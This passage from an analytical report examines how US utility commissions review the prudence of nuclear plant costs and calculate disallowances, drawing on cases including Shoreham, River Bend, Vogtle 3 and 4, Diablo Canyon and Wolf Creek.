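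Delay is the hardest thing to assess. A late delivery adds little to a plant's cost if other work would have held up the plant anyway, so the Michigan staff looked for delays on the critical path, the sequence of tasks that determines the finishing date. They then had to decide how much of each delay the utility could have prevented. They recommended disallowing about $365 million of the project's $3.08 billion cost, with roughly a third of the disallowance for delay.

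Shoreham required a larger effort. New York assigned eighteen full-time and fifteen part-time staff to its task force and hired consultants to help. They went through the files of 66 departments and offices and 58 managers, and interviewed 49 people. Their searchable archive eventually held more than 1.5 million pages on microfilm. In 1984 the staff recommended disallowing $1.55 billion of a projected $3.85 billion in costs.

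The staff's findings then become testimony, which the utility can contest with its own witnesses. The Shoreham hearing produced more than 11,600 pages of testimony and nearly 2,800 exhibits. One company witness claimed that the utility had been unable to communicate normally with federal nuclear regulators during part of the project. A letter from the New York State Department of Public Service (1983) shows that its staff sent that testimony to a lawyer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, presumably to check the claim.

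In New York, the administrative law judges who heard the evidence wrote a recommended decision, and the commissioners adopted most of it by a vote of four to three. In Louisiana's review of the River Bend reactor, the hearing examiner wrote no report after 40 days of hearings with about 53 witnesses, according to Chief Justice Calogero (1991) in *Gulf States Utilities v. PSC*. The commission's lawyers and consultants, who had argued against the utility, wrote one instead. The commissioners read summaries of the testimony, listened to a day of argument and voted. They published their reasons 42 days later in an opinion that relied heavily on the lawyers' report.

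The utility, Gulf States, said this was unfair because its opponents had helped write the decision. The Louisiana Supreme Court disagreed because Gulf States had seen the case against it, cross-examined the witnesses and answered the report before the vote. The court also held that setting rates is legislative work, in which staff may both argue a position and advise the commissioners. New York's arrangement still seems better, because the person who wrote the findings had heard the witnesses and had not argued for either side.

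### Continuing a project is also a decision

A utility can order a reactor for good reasons and still act imprudently by continuing to build it. Gulf States' River Bend plant is an example. The company chose a nuclear plant in the early 1970s after three detailed economic studies, when it expected to spend $307 million. It suspended the project in 1977, partly because demand growth had fallen. In February 1979 it decided to restart, when outside estimates of the cost ranged from $1.67 billion to $1.88 billion.

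The commission's consultants found that Gulf States had not studied the plant's economics at that site since 1974. The company pointed to several later comparisons, but one filled a single page, and the company's former president described many of them as "back-of envelope" studies. The nuclear industry had canceled thirteen reactors in 1978 and started one. Gulf States did have reasons to want a new plant. Demand had rebounded by 12 percent in 1977 and 10 percent in 1978, and Congress had just restricted the use of natural gas in power plants. The commission still found the restart imprudent and disallowed $1.4 billion of the company's $3 billion investment. The Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the disallowance.

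Commissions had reached similar conclusions about some abandoned plants. Texas disallowed $195 million of the $361 million that Houston Lighting & Power had invested in one plant, because the company should have stopped sooner. New York refused 30 percent of the cost of planning the New Haven reactor, because two utilities had pressed for a license in 1978, when they should have realized from slowing demand that they would not need it. In most abandonment cases that Burns and colleagues reviewed, however, the presumption of prudence helped utilities recover most or all of their costs.

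Two owners of the same plant can get opposite results. Boston Edison held 59 percent of the planned Pilgrim II reactor in Massachusetts, controlled the project, and canceled it in September 1981. State regulators decided the project had become intolerably uncertain by June 30, 1980, and refused to let Edison recover anything it spent after that date. New England Power owned about 11 percent and kept paying its share during the same fifteen months. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power sales, found that New England Power had acted prudently.

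In *Violet v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Campbell (1986) upheld that finding for a federal appeals court. New England Power expected demand to grow, worried about imported oil and had already canceled two reactors of its own. It was auditing the project, and staying in the project cost only about $187,000 a month. Rhode Island argued that the company had been imprudent to sign a 1972 contract that gave Edison control. Campbell found little evidence that a different contract would have changed what the company did after 1980. A commission must therefore connect the bad decision to the cost it wants to disallow.

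### What the commission found at Shoreham

Long Island Lighting's board approved Shoreham in 1965 as a 540-megawatt plant that would cost $124 million and open in 1973. By the end of 1987 it had cost more than $5 billion. It never entered commercial service, according to the New York State Comptroller.

Justice Yesawich (1987), in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y*, traced the trouble to 1968. The company's vice-president of engineering advised the board to postpone the project, but the board authorized a larger, 820-megawatt reactor. The company did not enlarge the secondary containment area around it, so although the equipment fit, workers kept getting in each other's way. There was no evidence that the company had checked the space before pouring the concrete.

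The company had put the engineering firm Stone and Webster in charge of the project, on the advice of an executive whose son-in-law represented the firm. The contract paid the firm its costs plus a fee, and the board had not approved it in advance, although company policy required it to. In August 1971, after a court ruling applied a new environmental law to nuclear licensing, the company stopped engineering work. It had aimed to complete 80 percent of that work without interruption and had reached 55 percent. When planning resumed a year later, Stone and Webster assigned less experienced engineers, and the drawings fell behind the construction work.

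The company also abandoned a method that worked. In 1976 a task force of selected staff took over part of the reactor building, scheduled the work carefully and supervised it closely. Piping work, then the main construction activity, became much faster. The company disbanded the task force in December, and within a month progress was slower than before the task force started. This is unusually good evidence of imprudence, because the managers had seen a better method succeed on their own site. The next year, a survey found that workers spent 21 percent of their time on direct work, compared with an industry average of 31.5 percent.

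The most expensive single failure involved the emergency diesel generators. Long Island Lighting bought them from the only bidder that had no nuclear experience, rejecting an experienced manufacturer whose bid was 4.8 percent higher. In 1983 a crankshaft broke during testing, and inspectors found cracks in the other two generators. The company blamed Stone and Webster's supervision and said the generators' manufacturer had concealed defects. The court replied that a utility cannot escape its duty to customers by handing the work to someone else.

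The commission announced its ruling in June 1985. The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry* quoted the commission's finding that the company "lost effective control" over costs and schedules from the outset. The company said that it had spent the money prudently but that rule changes, construction costs and opposition to the plant had held it back. In its full order that December, the commission set the disallowance at $1.395 billion.

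### How the commission reached $1.395 billion

| Cost disallowed | Amount |
|---|---|
| Excess engineering, 2.9 million hours | $140.8 million |
| Excess construction labor, 7.6 million hours | $399.8 million |
| Repairing and replacing the diesel generators | $95.0 million |
| Half the cost of delay | $759.0 million |
| **Total** | **$1,394.6 million** |

Ideally, the commission would have calculated the cost of each mistake, but Long Island Lighting could not supply reliable figures, so the staff compared Shoreham with other reactors. To estimate Shoreham's excess engineering hours, they used the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, a survey of 21 plants and the usual ratio of construction to engineering work. For construction labor, they used the share of time that workers at 34 other plants spent on direct work.

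The commission decided that Shoreham should have opened in August 1982, and it held the company responsible for $305 million for the delay up to April 1984. It added $524 million for later delay caused by the generators, then subtracted $70 million that it had already counted under engineering and labor. These amounts covered only half the cost of the delays, because the commission thought that local opposition and unusually strict federal scrutiny would have held up the plant even if the company had managed it well.

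The three dissenting commissioners would have disallowed at least $1.875 billion. New York's attorney general, the state Consumer Protection Board and Suffolk County supported them. They argued in court that shareholders should pay all the delay costs that mismanagement had caused, because other causes of delay did not excuse the company's mismanagement. Adding the cost of the other half of the delay to the majority's figure would have given more than $2.1 billion, so the dissenters must have calculated their minimum differently.

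The Appellate Division upheld about $636 million in disallowances for engineering, labor and the generators. It called industry averages clumsy and agreed that some of the comparisons were unfair to Long Island Lighting, though the commission had answered that others were too generous. But only the company could have supplied better figures, and the court would not let it benefit from its own poor records.

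The court did not accept the $759 million for delay, which was more than half the total. The administrative law judges had declared that about half the delay was beyond the company's control, but neither they nor the commission had explained why it was half. Mismanagement had given opponents time to organize, and their opposition had made the effects of the mismanagement worse. The court sent this part of the case back for specific findings, without saying whether half was too much or too little.

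### How a review goes wrong

A commission can treat a bad outcome as proof of a bad decision. Ohio's commission hired consultants to study the unfinished Zimmer reactor, and the consultants scored its management on a scale from 0 (good) to 3 (failure). One of the five functions they scored was "achievement of meaningful results", and an unfinished plant would probably score badly on that however carefully its managers had worked. The consultants rated the company's handling of the costs of redesigning a safety system as good, but the company complained that they had still charged it $326 million for the redesign.

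The amount the consultants blamed on mismanagement also depended on what the utility did next. It would be the entire $1.7 billion spent if the utility canceled the plant, and $1.3 billion if it converted the plant to burn coal. Reusing some of the equipment would reduce the loss, but it could not make the managers' earlier decisions any better. The utility said the consultants had simply blamed mismanagement for everything they thought a coal plant could not use. The commission did not have to adopt the study, and it later ordered its own investigation.

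Prudence reviews can also rest on opinion instead of evidence. In the National Fuel case, a gas company settled with its insurers over pollution at old gas plants, for about $37 million in cash and future coverage. In 1999 it divided the settlement among its subsidiaries according to the insurance premiums each had paid, which gave its New York utility 46 percent. The utility later incurred 85 percent of the cleanup costs. The commission's staff first wanted to credit customers with 85 percent of the settlement, though nobody could have known that figure in 1999. The commission chose 64 percent, the utility's share of the liabilities in a 1996 estimate.

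New York's highest court overturned that decision. The staff's only witness, an accountant, testified that premiums had nothing to do with the settlement but did not explain why the insurers' reasons for settling should determine how the company divided the money. The 1996 estimate was preliminary, and the company had prepared it to persuade insurers to pay. Chief Judge Lippman dissented, saying that it was strange to divide insurance money according to premiums and that the estimate at least concerned the pollution the settlement was meant to cover.

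Lippman may have been right about which method was better, but Graffeo answered that a utility may choose any reasonable method. The commission therefore has to show that the choice was unreasonable when the utility made it. Showing that another method was also reasonable, or even preferable, is not enough.

In some prudence reviews, nobody identifies what the utility should have done instead. *Utility prudency issues*, a 1986 conference paper, describes prudence as reasoned decision making among "reasonably available alternatives". A list of management failings doesn't show what a better decision would have cost. At River Bend, the commission's consultants knew that poor planning can produce a good result by luck, so they also looked for a cheaper option. They found one, a lignite (low-grade coal) plant that Gulf States could have built in the same time.

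### Whether hindsight enters anyway

Utilities object that reviewers cannot forget how a project ended, even under a rule against hindsight. Burns and colleagues partly agreed, noting that it would be hard to prove a decision unreasonable if it had turned out well. They also wondered how much experts' opinions always depend on knowing the result. Manzi added that a decision made in an emergency may look imprudent at a hearing years later. A company that has taken ten sensible risks can also expect a review of the ones that turned out badly.

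Reviewers have good reason to concentrate on losses, because customers have nothing to recover when a bad decision turns out well by luck. Knowing the outcome makes a review unfair only if it leads reviewers to judge the decision more harshly. The best protection against this is evidence that predates the outcome. At Shoreham, this included the vice-president's warning, the slightly higher bid for the generators and the task force's success.

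It was less clear whether Gulf States had acted prudently on River Bend. A consultant criticized the company for using simple methods to forecast demand growth of about 5.9 percent a year. But a 1978 industry forecast had predicted 6.2 percent for the region, and Calogero was persuaded that the company's forecast should be compared with others from the time. That criticism therefore looks like hindsight. The commission had a stronger case in faulting the company's failure to compare River Bend's lifetime cost with that of the alternatives.

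Courts sometimes uphold a finding of imprudence despite signs of hindsight. The Appellate Division admitted that some of the commission's language about Shoreham supported the company's complaint of hindsight, and that the evidence for some individual findings was "less than overwhelming". It still upheld the finding of imprudence because it found the overall picture clear. After the US Supreme Court declined to review the River Bend case in December 1991, the industry journal article *The U. S. Supreme Court and utility imprudence* concluded that utilities were "at the mercy of regulators".

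That goes too far, since courts overturned the findings about the Florida hook and National Fuel's insurance money. But the Florida case concerned an $11 million refund, and the National Fuel case in New York concerned less than $7 million. At Shoreham, where $759 million was at stake, the court asked the commission for a better explanation and did not order customers to pay.

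## Putting a dollar figure on imprudence

After a commission finds that managers acted imprudently, it has to decide how much of the plant's cost shareholders should bear. In principle, that is what the utility spent minus what the plant would have cost under sensible management. The commission has to estimate the second figure. It can use the utility's records, other plants, a reconstructed schedule or an earlier budget, or it can let the parties negotiate the amount shareholders bear. Georgia's review of the Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors, which ended in December 2023, drew on all of these.

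### Tracing each mistake to its cost

The most direct method is to take one mistake and add up what it cost. Suppose workers install cables in the wrong place, and moving them takes 50,000 hours at $80 an hour and $1 million of materials. The repair costs $5 million, plus financing charges on that amount. The commission needs time sheets that separate repairs from new work, and it has to allow for the errors that happen on any large project.

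In its 1985 order on Union Electric's Callaway reactor, Missouri's commission reviewed disputed costs item by item and kept nearly $400 million of the plant's roughly $3 billion cost out of rates. Itemizing helps on appeal because a court can reject one finding and leave the others in place.

At Vogtle, Georgia Power did some of this accounting itself. In *Direct Testimony*, three of its managers, Abramovitz, Haswell and Williams, listed $1.362 billion of spending that the company had decided not to charge to customers, but they denied that any of it was imprudent. Bechtel (the main contractor) and other firms had recorded the hours they spent redoing work. Fixing badly separated electrical cables and clearing a backlog of inspection records cost $30 million. The resulting delay cost another $165 million, so a commission that counted only the repairs would have missed most of the loss.

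The cost of general inefficiency is harder to trace than the cost of a faulty cable. Bechtel's direct construction work took about 66 percent more hours than planned. Georgia Power compared the project's productivity with the best level it had sustained on the site, and gave up $319 million of the extra cost on that basis. It still thought customers could reasonably pay another $413 million for poor productivity. A benchmark from the same site is lenient if managers ran the site badly throughout.

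### Comparing the plant with others

When a utility can't supply reliable records, a commission can compare its plant with others, as New York did for Shoreham's labor costs. The other plants need to be similar in design and age, and competently managed. If they were also badly run, the commission ends up excusing the utility's waste. If they were easier to build, shareholders may have to bear costs that managers could not avoid.

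Georgia had no good comparison, because no other American utility had finished a reactor of Vogtle's design, the AP1000. Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), written by engineering consultants for the commission's staff, instead used estimates for three other planned pairs of AP1000s. Adjusted to Vogtle's expected completion dates, these estimates ranged from $11.1 billion to $11.6 billion. The 2018 estimate for the whole Vogtle project, including the other owners' shares, was $17.1 billion before financing. The group thought the difference of roughly 50 percent was enough to cover the extra risks after Westinghouse went bankrupt.

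But utilities never finished any of those three pairs, so the group was comparing one budget with others. For one pair, V.C. Summer, the group used an early estimate of $9.8 billion, although the estimate had reached roughly $17 billion by the time the owners abandoned the project. With the later figure, Vogtle's budget would have had little or no margin.

### Reconstructing the schedule

To price a delay, reviewers estimate when a competent company would have finished, then work out what each extra month cost. They need to know which tasks were holding up completion, and small changes in their assumptions can greatly change the dollar figure. For example, two of the Georgia staff's experts disagreed about how much delay to excuse because of COVID. Vogtle Monitoring Group thought the pandemic had excusably delayed each reactor by four months, while JS Held, another consulting firm, allowed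 266 days for Unit 3 and 211 for Unit 4.

Adding up delays also risks counting some of them twice. In one calculation, Vogtle Monitoring Group predicted that Unit 3 would open 22 months after its target date of May 2021. The total included two months for mechanical installation, four for electrical installation and seven for bulk installation overall. The seven months seem to include the mechanical and electrical delays. Counting those delays only once reduces the total to 16 months and moves the predicted opening from March 2023 to September 2022.

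The group also used two different standards for the schedule. It thought the dates the commission had approved, November 2021 for Unit 3 and November 2022 for Unit 4, had never been achievable, and that March 2023 and March 2024 would have been more realistic. Unit 3 opened in July 2023, and the company then expected Unit 4 in March 2024, so neither reactor was late by the group's realistic dates once four months were allowed for COVID. Yet the group wanted shareholders to pay the financing costs of delay after March 2022 and March 2023, four months after the approved dates. Its reason was that Georgia Power had committed to the approved dates and the commission had relied on them, so the cutoffs were based on the company's promise rather than on how much delay its mistakes had caused.

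The group did find that trying to meet impossible dates had wasted money. Workers installed individual cables early so that engineers could test a component, then damaged some of them when installing the rest. Apart from the effects of COVID, the group attributed nearly all of the project's $4 billion overrun above $17.1 billion to such practices. Abramovitz and colleagues argued instead that the demanding schedule and early testing had exposed problems sooner and so helped Unit 4 go much faster.

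### Financing and replacement fuel

A disallowance should normally also remove the financing charges on the disallowed spending. If mismanagement delayed the plant, the commission also has to count the extra financing charges that the delay added to prudent spending.

Customers may also pay for replacement fuel, the extra cost of generating or buying power while the reactor is unavailable. Georgia Power expected the two Vogtle reactors to save about $289 million in fuel costs over the two years to March 2025. Its calculation of the cost of delay subtracted operating expenses, such as staff, that customers had not yet paid because the reactors weren't running, and added federal tax credits they had not yet received. It measured delay from the approved dates of 2021 and 2022, so it left out the earlier delay from the original dates of 2016 and 2017.

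### Using an approved estimate as a limit

A commission can avoid much of this reconstruction by refusing costs above an estimate it has already approved. If the estimate is too high, customers pay for waste, and if it is too low, shareholders bear costs that no manager could have prevented. The utility usually prepares the estimate and has conflicting incentives, because a high figure helps it recover its costs later but a low one makes the commission more likely to let the project continue.

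After Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, Georgia Power's sister company Southern Nuclear took over management of the Vogtle project. In January 2018, Georgia's commission approved a new forecast of $7.3 billion for Georgia Power's share. Commissioner Echols wrote in the motion behind that decision, *Echols Motion in Docket 29849* (2017), that it did "not impose a cost cap" or guarantee cost recovery. Later in 2018, the company raised its forecast by about $1.1 billion, including $694 million that it promised not to charge customers. Vogtle Monitoring Group thought the earlier estimate had probably been too low because the company was determined to finish. The $7.3 billion forecast nevertheless became the basis of the final settlement.

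### Negotiating the amount

The parties can also agree on a sum without deciding which mistakes caused which costs. In 1986 New York's commission approved such a settlement for Nine Mile Point 2, a reactor owned by five utilities. It limited the cost customers would cover to $4.16 billion, about $2.1 billion less than the plant's eventual cost. The reactor was still unfinished, so the limit also protected customers from later overruns.

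In 1988, California settled the case of Diablo Canyon, a pair of reactors owned by Pacific Gas and Electric. In 1981, after the first reactor was licensed, an engineer discovered that designers had used the wrong drawings for some of its earthquake supports. The commission's consumer advocates wanted to disallow $4.4 billion of the roughly $5.5 billion the plant had cost. Under the settlement, the company instead gave up recovering the plant's cost through the rate base, the ordinary method, and received a set price for each kilowatt-hour the reactors produced.

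People described the Diablo Canyon settlement as a disallowance of about $2 billion, but that figure assumed the reactors would produce 58 percent of their maximum output. At that rate, a 2,200-megawatt plant generates about 11.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would bring in $894 million at an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 80 percent, revenue would be $1.23 billion. Diablo Canyon ran far better than the settlement assumed, so customers paid much more than the $2 billion figure implied, and in 1995 the company agreed to lower prices. The settlement made shareholders bear the risk that the plant would perform badly, but it let them recover much of the supposed disallowance.

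### Who had to prove what at Vogtle

Earlier decisions limited what Georgia's final review could examine. The commission had certified $4.418 billion in construction costs for Georgia Power's 45.7 percent share, plus $1.695 billion in financing costs. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023) explains that a 2017 settlement then found the early spending prudent and divided the burden of proof for the rest. The 2018 decision also found costs up to $7.3 billion reasonable.

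| Georgia Power's construction spending | Position before the final review |
|---|---|
| First $3.569 billion | Already found prudent |
| From there to $5.680 billion | Presumed prudent, so challengers had to prove otherwise |
| From there to $7.3 billion | Already found reasonable, but the company had to prove prudence |
| Above $7.3 billion | The company had to prove both |

The commission twice gave the first figure as $3.509 billion in its order. This is probably a mistake, because the figure is $3.569 billion elsewhere in the order, in the attached settlement and in the company's testimony. The $60 million difference does not affect the final total.

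Georgia Power argued that customers could fairly cover $8.826 billion. Abramovitz and colleagues calculated that, to recover that amount, the company would have had to prove that $3.113 billion of spending was prudent. The settlement reduced the amount needing proof to $1.849 billion and left only $236 million of spending that the commission had not already found reasonable.

### Prudence and reasonableness in Georgia

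In Georgia, a cost above the certified amount has to pass separate tests of prudence and reasonableness. The state's Public Service Commission tests prudence by asking whether the utility's actions or failures to act increased costs, and reasonableness by comparing the result with a benchmark. It wrote that it could disallow spending above the benchmark "regardless of imprudent actions or inactions". Under either test, it can also disallow related costs such as financing, taxes and fuel.

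Suppose a reactor costs $9 billion and the benchmark is $7 billion. If managers made sensible decisions throughout, the prudence standard lets the utility recover all $9 billion. Under the reasonableness standard, the commission can still make shareholders bear the $2 billion above the benchmark. The commission therefore doesn't need to establish what went wrong, but the amount it disallows depends entirely on the benchmark.

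Georgia Power understood reasonableness more narrowly. Its managers thought the test concerned the amount spent on a prudent decision, and that they would meet it by acting as reasonable managers. Under that reading, the second test would give customers little extra protection from cost overruns.

An earlier Georgia case supports the commission's reading. *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Patty Durand* (Durand, 2023) quotes a 1990 ruling by the state's Court of Appeals on the first two Vogtle reactors. The court accepted that a prudent decision could lead to excessive costs, and that the utility should bear them because it had more control over the project than customers did. Durand, a consumer advocate and candidate for the commission, concluded that Georgia Power could not justify its overruns by proving it had been prudent.

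Albany CEO's *PSC's Public Interest Advocacy Staff & Georgia Power Reach Agreement on Vogtle* (2023), which reproduced the commission's announcement, calls prudence "a higher standard" than reasonableness. This is misleading, because a utility can pass the prudence test and fail the reasonableness test.

### How Georgia reached $7.562 billion

Georgia Power reached a settlement with the commission's Public Interest Advocacy Staff in August 2023, before the hearings. A manufacturers' association, the consumer group Georgia Watch and two other advocacy groups also signed. Staff explained the amount in a cover letter, the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Proposed Stipulated Agreement in Georgia Power Company’s Application to Adjust Rates* (2023):

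**$7.293 billion found reasonable in 2018 + $200 million for COVID + $36 million for property taxes + $33 million for construction monitoring = $7.562 billion**

About $40 million of the COVID amount paid for measures such as testing and an on-site medical facility. The other $160 million covered absences, distancing rules and interrupted work. The monitoring money paid for the commission's oversight of the project, which it had already agreed customers should fund.

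Georgia Power forecast that it would spend $10.188 billion, so the settlement left $2.626 billion with shareholders. That forecast is net of a $1.492 billion refund from Toshiba, which had guaranteed the work of its subsidiary Westinghouse. The staff letter has the right calculation, which is $11.646 billion of spending plus $33 million for monitoring, minus the refund. The commission's order has another error here, in a footnote that subtracts the refund from total spending of $11.77 billion and gets $10.278 billion.

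The staff's experts supported the settlement, but also gave the amounts they would have recommended if the case had gone to a full contest.

| Position | Construction cost customers would cover |
|---|---|
| Original certified amount, which critics favored | $4.418 billion |
| Lane Kollen, staff's ratemaking expert | $7.300 billion |
| Vogtle Monitoring Group | $7.528 billion |
| **Settlement** | **$7.562 billion** |
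| JS Held | $7.753 billion |
| Georgia Power's supporting case | $8.826 billion |
| Georgia Power's total forecast | $10.188 billion |

The commission reported two different figures for the Vogtle Monitoring Group. The first was $7.528 billion, which is the $7.562 billion settlement amount minus $34 million for monitoring and taxes that finishing the plant earlier would have saved. Later in the order, it reported $7.3 billion. The group had written that it was prepared to contest recovery above $7.3 billion but accepted $7.562 billion, mainly because of COVID. Most likely, $7.3 billion was the group's starting point and $7.528 billion included the COVID allowance.

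On construction costs, the settlement was much closer to the staff's position than to the company's, although a staff witness called it a midpoint between the two. Halfway between Kollen's $7.3 billion and the company's full spending would have been $8.744 billion. The settlement even let the company recover $191 million less than JS Held would have.

The settlement allowed more financing costs than Kollen would have. It removed the allowance for funds used during construction (AFUDC) on spending above $7.562 billion, and customers would pay about $437 million of AFUDC on the rest. Kollen would also have refused financing and replacement fuel costs after the approved completion dates of November 2021 and November 2022. The settlement did not deduct these separately, although the parties said the lower construction figure took replacement power into account. Earlier orders had already reduced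 the company's profit during construction as a penalty for delay.

By then, customers had paid much of the financing cost through the early charge on their bills. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, staff estimated that an average household would pay almost $1,000 for the project before Unit 4 was complete, twice what it would have paid if the reactors had been on time. The settlement provided no refund, but it cut shareholders' return on these financing charges to zero if Unit 4 was not in service by March 31, 2024. Unit 4 entered service on April 29, so this penalty lasted about a month.

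Other terms had nothing to do with the cost of imprudence. Georgia Power agreed to expand a discount for low-income customers, for example, but other residential customers would each pay about $1 a month for it. Such terms can help win over consumer groups, but they make it harder to judge how much each side conceded on the reactors.

### The two-day hearing

The commission held hearings on December 4 and 5, 2023, and approved the settlement two weeks later. Concerned Ratepayers of Georgia, a group that had followed the project from the beginning, counted one and a quarter days of hearings. The 1987 review of the first two Vogtle reactors had taken 42 days over five months. The group said the parties had negotiated in secret without inviting it or involving the staff's outside experts. It also complained that it got only 15 to 20 minutes to question a whole panel of witnesses.

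The hearing was short partly because the main opponents had already settled. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that parties to such settlements typically do not cross-examine each other's witnesses. Experts who had accused Georgia Power of mismanagement appeared in support of the same deal as the managers who denied the accusation. An outside group had to do most of the questioning in little time.

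When the settlement was announced in August, Georgia Power (2023) pointed out that the commission and its staff had monitored the project for 14 years, through 28 progress reports. That weakens the comparison with 1987, since much of the evidence already existed. But the commission had only reviewed the spending above $7.3 billion, not verified or approved it. Durand also pointed out that commissioners had repeatedly put off questions about overruns by promising a thorough review at the end.

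The staff defended the settlement mainly by arguing that it was a good deal for customers. In its letter, the staff valued the benefit at $2.33 billion in present value, or $6.756 billion in total payments over the reactors' lives. The commonly quoted saving of $2.626 billion is somewhat generous, because it includes $694 million that Georgia Power had already promised in 2018 not to charge. Excluding that amount, the company conceded $1.932 billion. The settlement allowed it to recover $1.264 billion less than the $8.826 billion it said it could justify.

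Settling still made sense on construction costs. If the staff had fought the case and won Kollen's figure, customers would have saved another $262 million. If the company had won its $8.826 billion, customers would have paid $1.264 billion more. If those were the only two possible results, the staff would have needed about an 83 percent chance of winning to make fighting the case worthwhile.

Including financing makes the choice closer. At the 7.78 percent return Georgia Power requested for the finished plant, one year's return on $7.562 billion is $588 million, although the reduced returns during construction would make the cost of delay lower. If a victory had also saved customers $500 million in financing and fuel, the staff would have needed only about a 62 percent chance of winning. The company had the burden of proof on the most expensive part of the project, and the staff's experts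 had documented years of mismanagement, so a contest might have been worth the risk.

More fundamentally, the critics objected to starting at $7.3 billion. Durand wanted to limit recovery to the original $6.1 billion, which included construction and financing. The comparable total under the settlement was about $11.1 billion, made up of its construction figure and the $3.5 billion of financing then forecast. The Georgia Public Service Commission gave her testimony no weight because she had not identified unreasonable decisions or calculated their cost, and had no experience building power plants.

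That answer is good under the prudence standard but weaker under the reasonableness standard, which needs only a benchmark. The certified cost was an obvious one. The commission could reply that it had replaced that benchmark in 2018, but Concerned Ratepayers alleged that the new figure came from a private deal between the commission's former chairman and the company's former chief executive. The final review did not reopen the 2018 decision, and even a longer hearing would not have addressed the objection if it had still started at $7.3 billion.

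A fully contested case could also have established which decisions were imprudent. Vogtle Monitoring Group believed that much of the project had been managed imprudently but thought the settlement made it unnecessary to identify specific actions. Georgia Power still maintained that it had spent every dollar prudently. The commission left shareholders to bear $2.626 billion without deciding whether the group or the company was right.

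## Disallowing costs that were prudently spent

A utility can lose money on a power plant even if its managers made no mistakes. Under the prudence test, customers pay for a sensible decision however badly it turns out. Under the used-and-useful test, and under newer rules based on a plant's economic value, commissions look at what customers are getting for their money, so shareholders can bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen. This can happen when the system doesn't need a finished plant, when a needed plant costs more than other sources of power, or when the utility cancels a plant before it produces anything.

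Burns and colleagues found in their 1985 review that few commissions relied on a single test. The test a utility preferred depended on whether the plant was finished. A finished reactor often passes the used-and-useful test because it is running, so opponents of a rate increase attack the prudence of its construction instead. A canceled reactor serves no customers, so the utility argues that it spent the money prudently.

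### Capacity the system does not need

A utility needs enough capacity to meet its peak demand, plus a reserve margin to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Anything beyond that is excess capacity:

**excess capacity = available capacity − peak demand × (1 + reserve margin)**

Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts and a capacity of 6,900 megawatts, including a new 1,000-megawatt reactor. With a reserve margin of 20 percent, it needs 6,000 megawatts, so it has 900 too many. But a utility has to build ahead of demand, so the commission may instead use the peak it expects a few years later. If demand grows by 2 percent a year, the peak will be about 5,520 megawatts in five years.

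| Reserve margin | Surplus at today's peak | Surplus at the peak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,150 MW | 552 MW |
| 20% | 900 MW | 276 MW |
| 25% | 650 MW | none |

All these margins and both dates are defensible, but depending on which are used, the surplus ranges from nothing to more than the reactor's entire capacity. The parties can also disagree about how much capacity the utility has. If it has just closed 200 megawatts of old plant that it could reopen, counting that plant as available adds 200 megawatts to the surplus.

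The commission must then decide which plant is surplus, which can matter more than the number of megawatts. If it excludes 276 megawatts of a reactor that cost $3,000 a kilowatt, it takes $828 million out of the rate base. If it excludes the same capacity from an old oil-fired plant with only $100 a kilowatt left to depreciate, it takes out less than $28 million. The utility will say that the oil plant is the idle one, because the reactor is cheaper to run. Its opponents will say that the system already had enough capacity before the reactor opened.

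Most commissions were reluctant to call a surplus imprudent if the utility had used up-to-date forecasting methods, according to Burns and colleagues. A commission that wanted shareholders to pay some of the cost therefore usually needed another reason.

### Power that costs more than the alternatives

A reactor can cost more than the alternatives even if it runs at full output and customers need all of its electricity. Under an economic-value test, the commission limits what customers pay to what the best alternative would have cost them. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to fuel, so a fair comparison has to count lower running costs in the reactor's favor.

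Suppose a coal plant would cost $1,000 a kilowatt to build, and a reactor's cheaper fuel would save customers $600 a kilowatt over its life, in present value. Customers would then break even on a reactor that cost $1,600 a kilowatt. If the reactor actually cost $3,000, the excess is $1,400 a kilowatt. But if the commission expects coal to be expensive and estimates the savings at $1,200, the break-even cost rises to $2,200 and the excess falls to $800. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that change in the fuel forecast reduces the excess by $600 million.

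The commission deliberately uses hindsight. It compares the costs of nuclear power and coal when the reactor is ready to run, although nuclear power may have looked cheaper when the utility ordered the reactor.

### Wolf Creek

Kansas applied all of these ideas to one reactor, Wolf Creek. Kansas Gas and Electric and Kansas City Power & Light each owned 47 percent of the plant, and a cooperative, Kansas Electric Power, owned 6 percent. In 1973 the plant was expected to cost $525 million. It opened in September 1985, more than four years late, at a cost of about $3 billion. Kansas Gas and Electric asked to raise its rates by 95 percent at once, or by 106 percent in five yearly steps.

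The legislature had prepared for this in 1984, when bills were forecast to rise by 40 to 110 percent. It gave the Kansas Corporation Commission, the state's utility commission, explicit power to deal with excess capacity. It also replaced "used and useful" with the slightly stricter "used and required to be used". The commission heard more than 160 technical witnesses and 475 customers, then issued its order in September 1985. In *Kansas Gas & Electric Co. v. Kansas Corporation Comm'n* (1986), the Supreme Court of Kansas set out how the order affected the Kansas part of the investment.

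| Reason | Amount | Do customers repay the capital? | Do customers pay a return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprudent construction | $183 million | No | No |
| Surplus capacity | $944 million | Yes, through depreciation | Only when they need the capacity |
| Excess over economic value | $266 million | Yes, through depreciation | Only if the plant's relative value rises |
| **Total** | **$1,393 million** | | |

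Only 13 percent of the total depended on a finding of mismanagement. The court's itemized figures for imprudence add up to about $283 million, probably for the whole plant and not just the Kansas share. Delays accounted for most of that amount.

The commission accepted the remaining $1.21 billion as prudently spent. Customers would repay it over the life of the plant, but shareholders and lenders would earn no return on it in the meantime. At an illustrative return of 10 percent, they would forgo $121 million in the first year. The actual loss was smaller because the commission let the companies defer some of their financing costs on the surplus capacity and recover them later.

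To measure the surplus, the commission chose a reserve margin of 20 percent, within the 15 to 25 percent that witnesses had suggested. It applied that margin to the peak demand it expected in 1990, five years after the plant opened, although no witness had proposed a standard for choosing the year. On that basis, Kansas Gas and Electric had 327 megawatts of excess capacity and Kansas City Power & Light had 314.

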